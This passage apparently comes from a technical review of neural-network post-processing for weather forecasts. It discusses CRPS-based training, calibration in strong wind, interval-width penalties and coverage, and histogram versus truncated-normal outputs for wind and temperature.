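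Changing the distribution may not be enough either. Wessel and colleagues also trained 100 networks that generate samples without assuming a distribution, and all were miscalibrated in strong wind. Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS to the training score helped both kinds of network. For the truncated normal, it roughly halved the average tail error and made the ordinary CRPS only 0.1% worse.

The CRPS is also not very sensitive to the width of a forecast. Baran and Mihalina added a penalty on interval width when training temperature networks and obtained intervals 8.2–12.5% narrower without worsening the CRPS. But making a perfectly calibrated normal forecast 10% too narrow raises its expected CRPS by only about 0.3%, while reducing the coverage of a 96% interval to about 94%. Forecasters who use such a penalty should therefore also check coverage.

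How much a fixed distribution worsens the forecasts depends on the variable. In *Statistical post-processing of wind speed forecasts using convolutional neural networks* (2020), Veldkamp, Whan and colleagues tested three kinds of output from the same type of network on Dutch winter wind. A histogram, in which the network chooses the probability of each narrow range, gave better forecasts than a truncated normal. But when Rasp and Lerch used a histogram for temperature, which is close to normally distributed, the forecasts were only about as good as the raw ensemble.
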